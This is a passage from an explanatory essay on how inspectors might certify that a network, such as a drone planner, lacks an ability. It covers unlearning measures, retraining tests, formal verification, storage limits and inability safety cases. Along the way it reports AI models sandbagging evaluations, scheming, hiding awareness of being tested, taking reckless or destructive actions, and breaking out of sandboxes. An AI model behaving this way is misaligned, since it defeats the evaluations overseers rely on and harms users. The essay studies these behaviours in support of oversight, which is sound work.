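Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measure based on many questions at once. They take a question about a topic, replace the identifying name with a neutral one, and subtract the activations for the second version from those for the first. The difference should reflect what the name means to the model. They repeat this for about 100 questions, divide the differences into ten batches, and find the average direction of each batch. If u and v are two of these directions, each scaled to length 1, and θ is the angle between them, then

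|u − v|² = 2 − 2 cos θ.

This measure is 0 when the directions are the same and 2 when they are at right angles. Peleg and colleagues predicted that the directions would be similar for topics a model has learned and scattered for topics it hasn't.

They compared questions about Harry Potter with questions about authors other researchers had invented for a benchmark. In all ten language models tested, the directions scattered more for the invented authors, by an average of 1.2 on this scale. A simple classifier using eight such measures was right every time on models it had not been trained on.

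Those detection rates are excellent, but the comparison has a weakness. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, whereas the benchmark covers many unrelated, invented authors. Replacing a different name in each batch could scatter the directions whether or not the model knows anything about those people. Peleg and colleagues also compared Star Wars with the same invented authors, but Star Wars is a single fictional world too. A fairer test would use questions about several real authors who have little connection to each other.

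The results after unlearning are mixed. One method left Llama-3-8B unable to reproduce any of the target answers but barely changed the geometry, which suggests that the knowledge survived. Across about 45 unlearned models, those with more scatter tended to recover less when the researchers put examples in the prompt (a correlation of −0.51). But on a related measure, models with more scatter tended to recover more when the researchers pushed the activations towards the removed topic (+0.48). More scatter therefore doesn't consistently indicate that knowledge is gone rather than suppressed.

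### Filtered against unlearned

None of these traces directly shows whether a capability is missing, hidden or suppressed. To find out, an inspector would need to compare a model that never had the knowledge with one that had it and then went through unlearning. A good internal measure would distinguish the two without retraining, but there does not yet seem to be a published one with a measured detection rate.

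Peleg and colleagues say that the ideal reference would be a model trained on text that excludes the topic, but they consider this too expensive and use invented authors instead. Anyone can download such models for one area of biology. According to the page for EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, O'Brien and colleagues' suite contains 18 models, with one trained on unfiltered data and 17 with filtering or other safeguards, and up to 101 saved stages of the first part of training. The suite is partly intended for interpretability research, and O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that hardly anyone had studied what deep or shallow ignorance looks like inside a network. A blue team could sort the unlabeled filtered and circuit-broken models using activations alone and count its mistakes. With so few models from one training recipe, a perfect score would support only a modest claim about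 sensitivity.

There is good evidence that we can't tell from a model's outputs whether a capability is missing or only hidden or suppressed. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) began with an "oracle" model that had never trained on the unwanted data and a reference model that had. Researchers trained the reference model and a randomly initialized network to match the oracle's outputs. All three then behaved alike, but when the researchers fine-tuned them on the unwanted data, the former reference model learned it much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. Its weights had kept effects of the earlier training that tests of its outputs could not detect.

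As in that experiment, an inspector who has an oracle to compare with can use retraining to test for suppressed knowledge. Fast relearning is good evidence of such knowledge, but slow relearning may mean only that the unlearning has made the model harder to train. *UNO* (2025) retrained image generators for 50 steps on 20 examples of something they had unlearned. On photographs of faces, every unlearned model recovered more than a model that had never seen the examples, but on handwritten digits they all recovered less.

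Comparing a model with an oracle before any retraining can also mislead. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) built oracles for 45 combinations of model and random seed, giving each oracle the same additional training as the model under test but without the data to be forgotten. It found that a standard criterion, which scores a model by how closely its outputs match the oracle's on questions used in training, can reward a model for keeping some of the knowledge. A test may also miss a real removal. *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) retrained models without the data to be forgotten, so that the removal was exact, and in one of its comparisons the original and retrained models were hardly distinguishable.

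Even a perfect measure of what a network contains would not show how it responds to training. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) concludes that the amount of information about a topic left in the weights can't by itself guarantee slow recovery. A guarantee also has to limit how training to restore that information can proceed. For example, two networks may contain equally little information about Python, but one may learn it much more easily.

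The drone network is small enough that the inspector could make an oracle by training a second planner with the same design on maps alone. The inspector could then compare how quickly the two planners learn to code. The second planner would be a better baseline than a random network because both planners would share any advantage that route planning gives in learning to code. If they learned at the same speed, the developer's network would be less likely to have a hidden coding ability, at least for the kinds of program tested.

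This comparison works best when the developer is honest or careless. A determined developer might make the network resist retraining, and under standard cryptographic assumptions can plant behaviour that no efficient inspection would detect. An inspector who seriously suspects the developer would do better to use the second planner in the drones, if it flies them well enough, because its training data contained no code.

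## Can an upper limit on a network's abilities be proved?

Unlike the result of a retraining test, a proven limit would hold even if the developer were hostile. But the proofs of inability described so far, which are based on merged inputs and on a planner's wrong model of its world, are far from ruling out general language, coding or planning abilities.

Some researchers have tried to prove broader limits by analysing a network's learned weights with formal verification or compact proofs. Others have used arguments based only on the network's design or size, which still hold after any further training that changes neither.

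### Checking every input in a region

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a statement of the form "for every input x in a region X, the network's output N(x) lies in a set Y". For an image classifier, X might contain every image that differs slightly from one photograph of a stop sign, and Y might contain every output that ranks "stop sign" first. A proof would cover all the images in the region, instead of one at a time as in testing. If the statement is false, the verifier may find a counterexample.

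Suppose a network takes one number x between −1 and 1, computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and outputs y = a + b. We want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method calculates the range of each value from the ranges of its inputs. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the method concludes that y lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose to prove the claim. For y to reach 2, a and b would both have to be 1, which is impossible for any x.

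The verifier can fix this by splitting the region. When x is positive or zero, b is 0, and when x is negative, a is 0. In both cases, y is at most 1. Another method avoids splitting by tracking how each neuron depends on x. In this range, a is at most (x + 1)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2, and these limits always add up to 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best current tools combine such linear limits with splitting.

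Splitting can take an extremely long time. Each neuron of this type is either off or passing its input on, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the verification problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that have no known fast method. For example, one benchmark in the competition turns a logic puzzle with yes-or-no variables into a network that can produce a certain output only if the puzzle has a solution. Proving that the network never produces this output amounts to proving that the puzzle is unsolvable.

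Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case, but an inspector can't count on a hostile developer to provide an easy one. Another benchmark uses a program called ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing the function it computes.

### How far verification has got

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition. The main track had 3,373 problems, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94%) with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The networks and regions vary greatly in size.

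| Network | Parameters | Region to check |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values of a photograph |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 in each pixel value of a small picture |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | A box around the rephrasings of one sentence |
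| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | All states within set limits, described by two to six numbers |

The VGG-16 benchmark dates from 2022 and the vision transformer benchmark from 2023, so the sizes of these two networks had not changed by 2025. The drone network is smaller than VGG-16, but its developer's claim covers every possible map rather than only those close to a few given maps. The control benchmark is closer to that claim because it covers the whole range of states, but its networks are thousands of times smaller than the drone network.

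A proof can also be wrong if the program that produced it is faulty. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to produce proofs that other programs can check.

Proving an upper limit is even harder for language models. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a verifier that can only query a model must, in the worst case, try every text the claim covers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible texts of just ten tokens.

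A verifier that reads the weights can do better, but none can yet handle a full language model. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore verify one layer at a time. They study whether sparse autoencoders still describe a model correctly when its input is reworded. In the worst layer of GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the overlap between the 20 most active features before and after to 0.27, where 1 means identical. Ladner and Althoff then retrained one layer's autoencoder to make it easier to verify. This lowered the proven limit on its error by about 90%, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would survive rewording. Part of this instability comes from the model itself, whose next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-word replacements. An inspector would need much stronger guarantees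 than these to infer from a list of active features that a network was not processing code.

### Why "has no coding ability" is not yet a property

A verifier could not check the developer's claim as it stands, even with unlimited computing power, because the verifier needs X and Y as mathematical conditions. Nobody has a formula for the set of maps that encode a programming problem or the set of routes that count as a correct program. The difficulty would remain even if the programs were written as ordinary text, because Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every program whether it does what a specification requires.

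Suppose the inspector settles for a list of tasks T and counts a program as correct if it passes some fixed tests. An encoding e turns each task t into a map, and a decoder d turns the resulting route into a program. With one encoding and one decoder, the inspector needs no verifier, since running the network once per task gives its exact score. But absence under further training is a claim about all of them:

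for all e, d, and θ′ in B(θ): the share of tasks t with d(N_θ′(e(t))) correct is at most b.

Here θ is the network's current weights, B(θ) is the set of all weights that training could reach within the elicitation budget, and b is the highest score that still counts as lacking the ability. The formula also has to exclude decoders that write the program themselves, and there is no accepted mathematical test for whether a decoder does this.

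Verification can support narrower claims in the meantime. For example, it might prove that changing the colours on a map never moves a waypoint by more than a metre. As long as the network's weights stay fixed, nobody could then use colour alone to give it problems whose answers require larger differences between routes.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

General-purpose verifiers make little use of what researchers know about a particular network's circuits. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) build their proofs from that knowledge. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models answer correctly for 99.92% of all possible sequences.

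In this circuit, the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, multiplying the weight by about 3.4 for each increase of 1. It then copies what it attends to into the output. For the sequence 10, 20, 31, 30, about 77% of the attention goes to 31 and nearly all the rest to 30, so the network answers 31.

The longest proof does not use this explanation and runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter one uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain simple sequences, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the more varied ones. The shortest proofs also use the finding that attention depends mainly on the size of a number. They group all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case within the group.

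| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Proven accuracy, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |

The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, but the shorter proofs guarantee a lower accuracy because each shortcut replaces an exact calculation with a worst case. In the last row, Gross and colleagues also use a trick to avoid combining contradictory worst cases from different parts of the calculation, as with the two neurons that could not both be 1. Without it, the proven accuracy falls to 34.9%.

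*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this trade-off as a way to judge explanations of any network. A more accurate explanation leads to a tighter bound, and a simpler one leads to a shorter proof. This would give an inspector a much stricter test of an explanation than researchers get by setting the unexplained parts to their average values.

### How unexplained parts weaken the bound

A proof has to allow for the worst possible effect of any part of the network it doesn't explain. One small unexplained effect may do little harm, but the worst case grows quickly when there are many. Suppose 10,000 unexplained effects each raise or lower a score by 1. If their signs are random, the total is typically around 100 in size, but a proof that can't rule out that they all have the same sign has to allow for 10,000.

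Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in their tiny networks. The pattern that makes attention increase with size is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest pattern in the same calculation. But that calculation multiplies several matrices. When the researchers simplified each one separately and assumed the small errors combined in the worst way, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out.

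These proofs all set a lower limit on how well a network does a task, but certifying that a capability is absent requires an upper limit. The method can also prove upper limits, since Gross and colleagues' theorem has the form "the average score is at least b" for any score with a formal definition. If a wrong answer scores 1 and a right answer scores 0, proving that the average score is at least b also proves that accuracy is at most 1 − b.

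For example, suppose the parts of a network that researchers understand put a wrong answer ahead of the right one by at least three points on 80% of the questions. If the remaining parts can change the gap by at most two points, the network gets all those questions wrong, and its accuracy is at most 20%.

A proof of an upper bound has to assume that the unexplained parts of the network, where a hidden ability would be, help as much as possible. If those parts are large enough to answer every question, the bound is 100%. An upper bound that allowed for changes as drastic as those the adversary caused in Bushnaq and colleagues' model would be useless.

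Even a tight upper bound would cover only one defined task, one way of encoding it and one set of weights, which is far less than the drone developer claims. Gross and colleagues' experiments did not even cover the feed-forward layers that most transformers have.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might keep worst-case errors from accumulating by aiming for guarantees about the typical case. The Alignment Research Center, which funded their work, develops methods of this kind. These methods treat effects as unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so the 10,000 unexplained effects would count as roughly 100. The result is an estimate calculated from the weights, and it can be wrong.

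The centre's May 2026 paper estimates a network's average output without running it on any examples. A single neuron shows why this can be efficient. If z follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of max(0, z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average to within about 1% by random sampling takes around 21,000 values of z.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extend the calculation to whole networks of fully connected layers. They start from normally distributed inputs and calculate the average of each activation and how the activations vary together, layer by layer. More elaborate versions also track higher-order cumulants, which measure how far the activations depart from a normal distribution.

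For networks with a fixed number of layers, each n neurons wide, they prove that their best method needs about 1/n as much computation as sampling to reach the same accuracy, if n is large enough and the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and averages over networks with random weights. In experiments with networks 256 neurons wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions did worse than sampling.

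The results for rare events are the most relevant to an inspector. Using the computation needed to run 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around two in a million with a typical relative error below 30%. That many samples would have about a 1% chance of including such an event. If a network did something dangerous on one map in 500,000, ordinary tests would probably miss it, but this method might reveal the risk.

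So far the method works well only on networks with random weights, which have no abilities to find. Wu and colleagues consider trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary to be open problems, and expect both to require information about how someone trained or chose the weights. The inspector has only the finished file and so lacks this information. The method also needs a formula for the distribution of inputs, and nobody has one for maps that might encode programming problems. Even if researchers solve these problems, a hostile developer could choose weights whose effects are related in ways the estimate ignores.

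### What a transformer cannot do in one pass

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so each pass takes the same number of sequential steps, however long the input is. Some problems seem to need more sequential steps as the input grows, so a transformer should fail on long versions of them.

How much mathematicians can prove depends on how they model attention. In the simplest model, each attention head copies information from exactly one position. Agarwal and colleagues cite a theorem by Angluin and colleagues about transformers of this kind that only look backwards and choose the rightmost position when there is a tie. These transformers recognise exactly the star-free languages, a well-studied class of text patterns. The class excludes parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, so no transformer of this design can answer it for strings of every length.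 This fully certifies that the ability is absent, and because the theorem applies to all possible weights, further training can't add it.

Real transformers are less limited because their heads average over many positions. Multiplying the average of a string of 0s and 1s by its length gives the number of 1s, and a network that has this count can in principle work out whether it is odd. Agarwal and colleagues link averaging attention to a larger class of problems called TC⁰, which can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose gates can output the majority value of their inputs. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that transformers with realistic numerical precision can also solve only problems in this class.

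Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, someone swaps two cups at a time, and the task is to say where the ball ends up. If the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, as most computer scientists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for every number of swaps. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, so a certificate based on this result would rest on an unproven assumption.

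The limit largely disappears when the model can write out its intermediate steps. After each swap, it writes down where the ball is. The next position depends only on the last one and the next swap, so with five positions and ten possible swaps, a table of 50 entries is enough. Each token the model writes becomes part of its input and triggers another pass through all the layers. A thousand swaps then take a thousand passes, so the number of sequential steps grows with the problem. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that if the number of written steps can grow polynomially with the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

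These limits are little help in determining whether a particular network has a general ability. The same one-pass limit applies to transformers that write good code today and to those that can't code at all. It also concerns inputs of unlimited length, so a network could still handle short ones, for example by memorising the answers for all 10,000 possible sequences of four swaps.

The limit could matter more for a planner that produces a whole route in one pass and never sees its own output. But a user could draw each route onto the next map and run the network again. A certificate based on the network's depth therefore has to state how many runs the elicitation budget allows and what information may pass between runs.

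### How much a network can store

A network with 20 million parameters of 16 bits each has 320 million bits of weights, or 40 megabytes. A given design with b bits of weights allows at most 2^b different networks, so training can produce at most that many different behaviours. If a random table takes M bits to write down, the chance that some setting of the weights reproduces all of it is at most 2^(b − M).

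Suppose someone assigns random eight-digit numbers to 20 million telephone customers. Each number carries about 26.6 bits of information, so the whole directory takes about 66 megabytes. If a network of a fixed design has weights that take up well under 66 megabytes, the chance that any setting of those weights could hold the whole directory is effectively zero. This proof covers every training method and doesn't require anyone to understand the weights.

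Trained networks seem to store much less than the strict maximum. For *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters. On random data, which a model can only memorise, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Parameters | Estimated storage at 3.6 bits each | Strict maximum at 16 bits each |
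|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 45 kilobytes | 200 kilobytes |
| 10 million | 4.5 megabytes | 20 megabytes |
| 20 million | 9 megabytes | 40 megabytes |

The figure of 3.6 depends on the type of model and data. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites work by Allen-Zhu and Li that found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 when transformers memorised random labels. At that rate, the drone network would hold 2 megabytes instead of 9. Each figure measures what one kind of training achieved, and a better method might store more. A certificate should therefore use the strict maximum, and double it if the file uses 32 bits per weight.

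### Where size begins to exclude an ability

Storage limits work well for ruling out knowledge of large collections of facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a large public database. That is 50,000 times the size of the drone network, so the inspector can be confident that the network has not memorised an encyclopedia.

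General abilities may need much less storage, because a short rule can cover an unlimited number of cases. A textbook program for finding shortest routes takes less than a kilobyte, and a program that searches for a plan under any rules it receives need not be much longer. A neural network may store such programs less efficiently, but even 45 kilobytes leaves plenty of room for them. We therefore can't use size to rule out general planning in either of the smaller networks in the table, let alone in the drone network. Coding is partly similar, since the rules of a small programming language fit on a few pages, but knowledge of thousands of software libraries takes far more space.

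In *TinyStories* (2023), Eldan and Li trained small language models on simple stories that used only words a typical three- or four-year-old understands. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters wrote several paragraphs of fluent, consistent story with almost perfect grammar. The stories had a narrow vocabulary and subject matter, so this result doesn't show that 10 million parameters are enough for general language ability. But the drone network, with 20 million parameters, is large enough for simple, fluent English, so its size doesn't rule out all language ability.

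An adult's knowledge of English takes more storage. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that a typical adult speaker has learned about 1.5 megabytes of information about the language, mostly word meanings. If a network needed the same amount, it would need at least 750,000 parameters at the strict maximum of 16 bits each, or about 3.3 million at the rate Morris and colleagues measured. A network with 100,000 parameters would then be too small at either rate. But this is a rough estimate for people, and a network might store the same knowledge more compactly or manage with less of it.

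Any such calculation also has to count the information that a user supplies. In 1996, Rogozhin described a universal computing machine with four states and six symbols, so its table of instructions has at most 24 entries. A network with a few hundred weights could store that table. If a user ran the network in a loop, with a long tape holding its program and memory, it could carry out any computation. The network's size would not limit what the whole system could do, but almost all of the ability would come from the tape. A size certificate for the drone network therefore needs a limit on the information in its inputs as well as its weights, including any adjustable frame around the map.

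If the developer could shrink the planner to 100,000 parameters and still fly the drones safely, the inspector could rule out some abilities without interpreting the network. These would include a large store of facts and, if the estimate for English is roughly right, an adult's command of the language. But a planner of that size could still contain a compact method for general planning or a basic coding skill.

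## How is internal evidence used in claims that a system lacks an ability?

Commercial language models are far too big for anyone to rule out an ability on the basis of size, and nobody can prove a useful upper limit on what they can do. Their developers still have to decide whether each new model is safe to release, and they often reason that it can't cause a certain harm because it lacks the ability. Some researchers want developers to set out this reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Industries such as nuclear energy and aviation already use safety cases.

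### The inability argument

In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) give a template for arguing that a model is not capable enough to make hacking much more dangerous. They call this an inability argument because it has to hold even if someone removes every safeguard. A developer could argue instead that safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would reliably behave well even though it could do harm.

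These arguments are easy to confuse when the same model is released with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, which mask its abilities without removing them.

The template has four levels:

1. The objective is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
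2. Risk models describe how harm could come about, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technically minded non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
3. Proxy tasks stand in for the real attack. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. The developer needs expert opinion or experiments with people to show that scores on these exercises predict real attacks, and to find the score that corresponds to an apprentice.
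4. The evaluation has to show that the model stays below that score.

The argument is that a model that could cause the harm would score at least t on the tasks, and this model scored less than t, so it can't cause the harm. This has the same form as the argument from a missing internal structure, but uses a test score instead.

The first premise is the weak one, because a capable model may also score below t. Goemans and colleagues say this could happen because the evaluators didn't try hard enough or because the model is sandbagging. They want evaluators to address the first problem by improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain. Fine-tuning is also their main answer to sandbagging, since a model would find it hard to keep failing while training pushes it towards correct solutions. A model whose abilities had suddenly jumped might still be able to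 keep failing, so they suggest tracking how performance grows with model size and compute across a family of models.

They list several ways this could still go wrong. For example, a state might have better training data than the evaluators and so bring out more of the ability. Setting t low leaves some margin for this. They assume, without support, that these are the only two reasons for a misleadingly low score, and they make several similar assumptions of completeness.

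No step of the template uses an analysis of the model's weights or activations, though one could be useful. It could reveal signs that the model was holding back, which would count against the claim that it isn't sandbagging. It could also explain why the model fails the exercises, which could help show whether it would fail in a real attack for the same reason.

*Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of a template it helped write, warns that confidence in an inability argument should fall as scores approach the threshold. More capable models will need arguments about safeguards too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) likewise predicts that early safety cases will rely on inability but later ones mostly won't, because models will eventually cross the thresholds.

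### A published case and its reviewers

Google DeepMind argued in a 2025 safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the argument has two parts. The first is that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it were as stealthy as the most skilled humans and had at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of its own circumstances. The second is that tests indicate Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

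A team of six spent about four person-months on the review. For each claim, they asked how much more likely the test results would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They concluded that the results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini does not robustly show such stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weakly support the more important claim that Gemini lacks this stealth in actual use. They reached the same conclusion about situational awareness.

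The reviewers gave no figures because they thought any would be too subjective. But if a model with the ability would fail such tests half the time, a failure only lowers an initial 10% probability that the model has the ability to about 5%.

Barrett and colleagues object that the tests observe behaviour on particular tasks, whereas the claim is about the absence of an internal capability. DeepMind also offers no proof that Gemini wasn't sandbagging. Barrett and colleagues think black-box behavioural tests alone can't justify such a high-stakes decision. They recommend more diverse evidence but don't argue that interpretability could already provide the missing evidence.

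They also question whether stealth is the right ability to rule out. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The crash required only access to a privileged channel and a failure of ordinary checks, not stealth. Even conclusive proof that Gemini lacks stealth would therefore leave some ways it could cause severe harm.

The review may be somewhat harsh. The reviewers apply the standards for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make one or meant it as research. They also praise the case's clear structure and DeepMind's decision to publish it.

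Mahran explains that more tests of the same kind would not settle the matter. If a model makes finer distinctions than its evaluator, it can ignore them and answer every question exactly as a weaker model would. An evaluator who sees only the answers can't tell the two models apart. A safety case that argues for inability from behaviour alone must therefore assume that the model cooperates. This result applies to a model with fixed weights. Fine-tuning produces a different model, which may stop imitating the weaker one, as Cedar did in the auditing game.

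### What Anthropic's system cards use internals for

A system card is a report that a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic's cards use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make novel ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) judges that the model has passed CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". The company therefore relies on safeguards for known weapons and on the model's inability to help with novel ones.

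Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reaches the same verdict. The summary bases this on performance across the evaluations, where Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had disqualified the earlier model from CB-2. The card also finds that Opus 5.5 is far from able to substitute for Anthropic's researchers and engineers, citing outside testing and "internal measures". These measures track the pace of the company's own development, not the inside of the network, and they did not show that AI had doubled that pace for a sustained period.

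For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic again found that CB-2 had not been reached. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the card's account of an exercise in which teams of experts wrote reports with the model's help and graders scored them. No report has ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, and most participants said that without it they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours allowed.

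The card also mentions significant operational problems that the software and tools around the model may have caused. Better tools might have raised the scores, which matters for a claim that the model lacks an ability. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but complains that nobody knows which result would have led to the opposite verdict.

He rejects the finding on AI research. Days earlier, METR, which tests AI models, had estimated that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate was for a different, internal model, but he considers the two models reasonably close in ability. If the limit is a factor of two, as in the Opus 5.5 card, this is the situation in which the AI Security Institute says confidence should fall.

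Anthropic uses interpretability mainly for questions other than whether a model lacks an ability. In its June 2026 card for Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals, and that its activations indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. Anthropic also reports that the model doesn't always say so when it is aware of being tested.

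Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to using internal evidence to support a claim of inability. One section covers inhibiting the model's internal representations of being tested, and its tests include LAB-Bench, which measures biology knowledge. In such a check, researchers find directions in the activations that represent being tested, suppress them, and run the test again. If the score rises, the original score was too low.

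An unchanged score is harder to interpret. The model may already have been performing at its full ability. It may also have recognised the test through a mechanism that the researchers did not suppress, or the intervention may have harmed its performance about as much as it helped. The check can show that a score is misleading, but it doesn't search for the ability itself.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in real use. In response, the company draws on monitoring during training, transcript reviews, outside testing and interpretability.

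### How much weight internal evidence can bear

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability could do more than check other tests. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability could be an evaluation in its own right if its claims were falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

They give the example of a translation model with a neuron that leads it to choose masculine words. In a toy data set where all the men are doctors and all the doctors are men, the neuron might detect doctors, which would make the model biased, or it might detect men, which would not. Both readings fit all the data, and only sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors could tell them apart. Similarly, if an inspector of the drone network has seen only ordinary maps, a feature labelled "obstacle ahead" might also respond to an unmatched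 bracket on a map that encodes a program.

Lee and colleagues think many current findings do not meet their standard. Changing one feature often affects several behaviours, the effect varies between similar inputs, and several features may seem to control the same behaviour. In one study they cite, researchers found a feature for refusal in chat-formatted text that did not carry over to web text.

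Their standard is useful for claims of absence because it requires the inspector to make a prediction. For example, an inspector might predict that after training on 10,000 solved problems, the network will still solve fewer than 10% of new ones. Another team could refute that with one experiment, but would have little to test if the inspector claimed only that the network contains no coding mechanism.

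Barez, who also worked on that paper, is more cautious in a November 2026 survey with colleagues. They conclude that interpretability should be one part of a layered defence, not a guarantee of safety by itself. Two of their reasons are that researchers examine only part of a model's computations and often search a substitute, such as a sparse autoencoder, which may lack a mechanism that the model has. They describe such a search that finds nothing as "far from a useful guarantee" where safety is critical.

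Even a careful explanation of an entire small network may later prove incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn certain mathematical operations. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete. A certificate based on the first explanation would have needed to be revised twice.

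Other researchers hope for complete understanding, which Dario Amodei considers a realistic goal and Neel Nanda does not. Barez and colleagues warn that waiting for it could be impractical and delay useful systems. Computation is part of the problem, since training cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of processor time. This objection is much weaker for a drone planner with 20 million parameters, where the harder problem is knowing when the explanation is complete.

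For now, the survey recommends that researchers report how much they examined and with which tools. For example, they should write that they found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring tenth of connections, rather than that no such circuit exists. The survey also recommends supporting the result with behavioural tests, attempts to disprove it and, where possible, formal verification.

### A statement the inspector could sign

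The inspector of the drone network could follow this advice and still give the developer a useful statement, such as the one below, which covers coding. Its figures are invented, but they are all of a kind an inspector could measure.

1. This statement concerns one file of 20 million weights, which the inspectors identify by its checksum. The network receives one map at a time and returns one route.
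2. The inspectors encoded 500 short programming problems as maps, using ten encodings that they fixed in advance. The network solved none of the problems under any encoding.
3. They then trained a copy of the network on 10,000 solved problems, using 5% of the computing that its original training took. The copy solved 4% of new problems, below the limit of 10% that the inspectors had set beforehand. A second planner, which they had trained on maps alone, solved 5% after the same treatment.
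4. They ran linear and nonlinear probes at every layer and searched the weights for parts that respond to the structure of programs. This procedure flagged all 59 planners that another team had trained to code by a variety of methods, and 3 of 60 planners that had seen only maps. It did not flag this network.
5. The inspectors divided the weights into 9,000 pieces and can explain 6,300 of them. With the other 2,700 switched off, the network plans an acceptable route on 81% of test maps, compared with 98% when it is intact.
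6. The inspectors assume that the developer did not design the network to defeat these tests.
7. The statement lapses after a year. It lapses sooner if anyone changes the weights, feeds the network's routes back in as new maps, connects it to another model, or optimises inputs to make it do other work. It also lapses if anyone plants a coding ability that the procedure misses or finds a cheaper way to bring one out.

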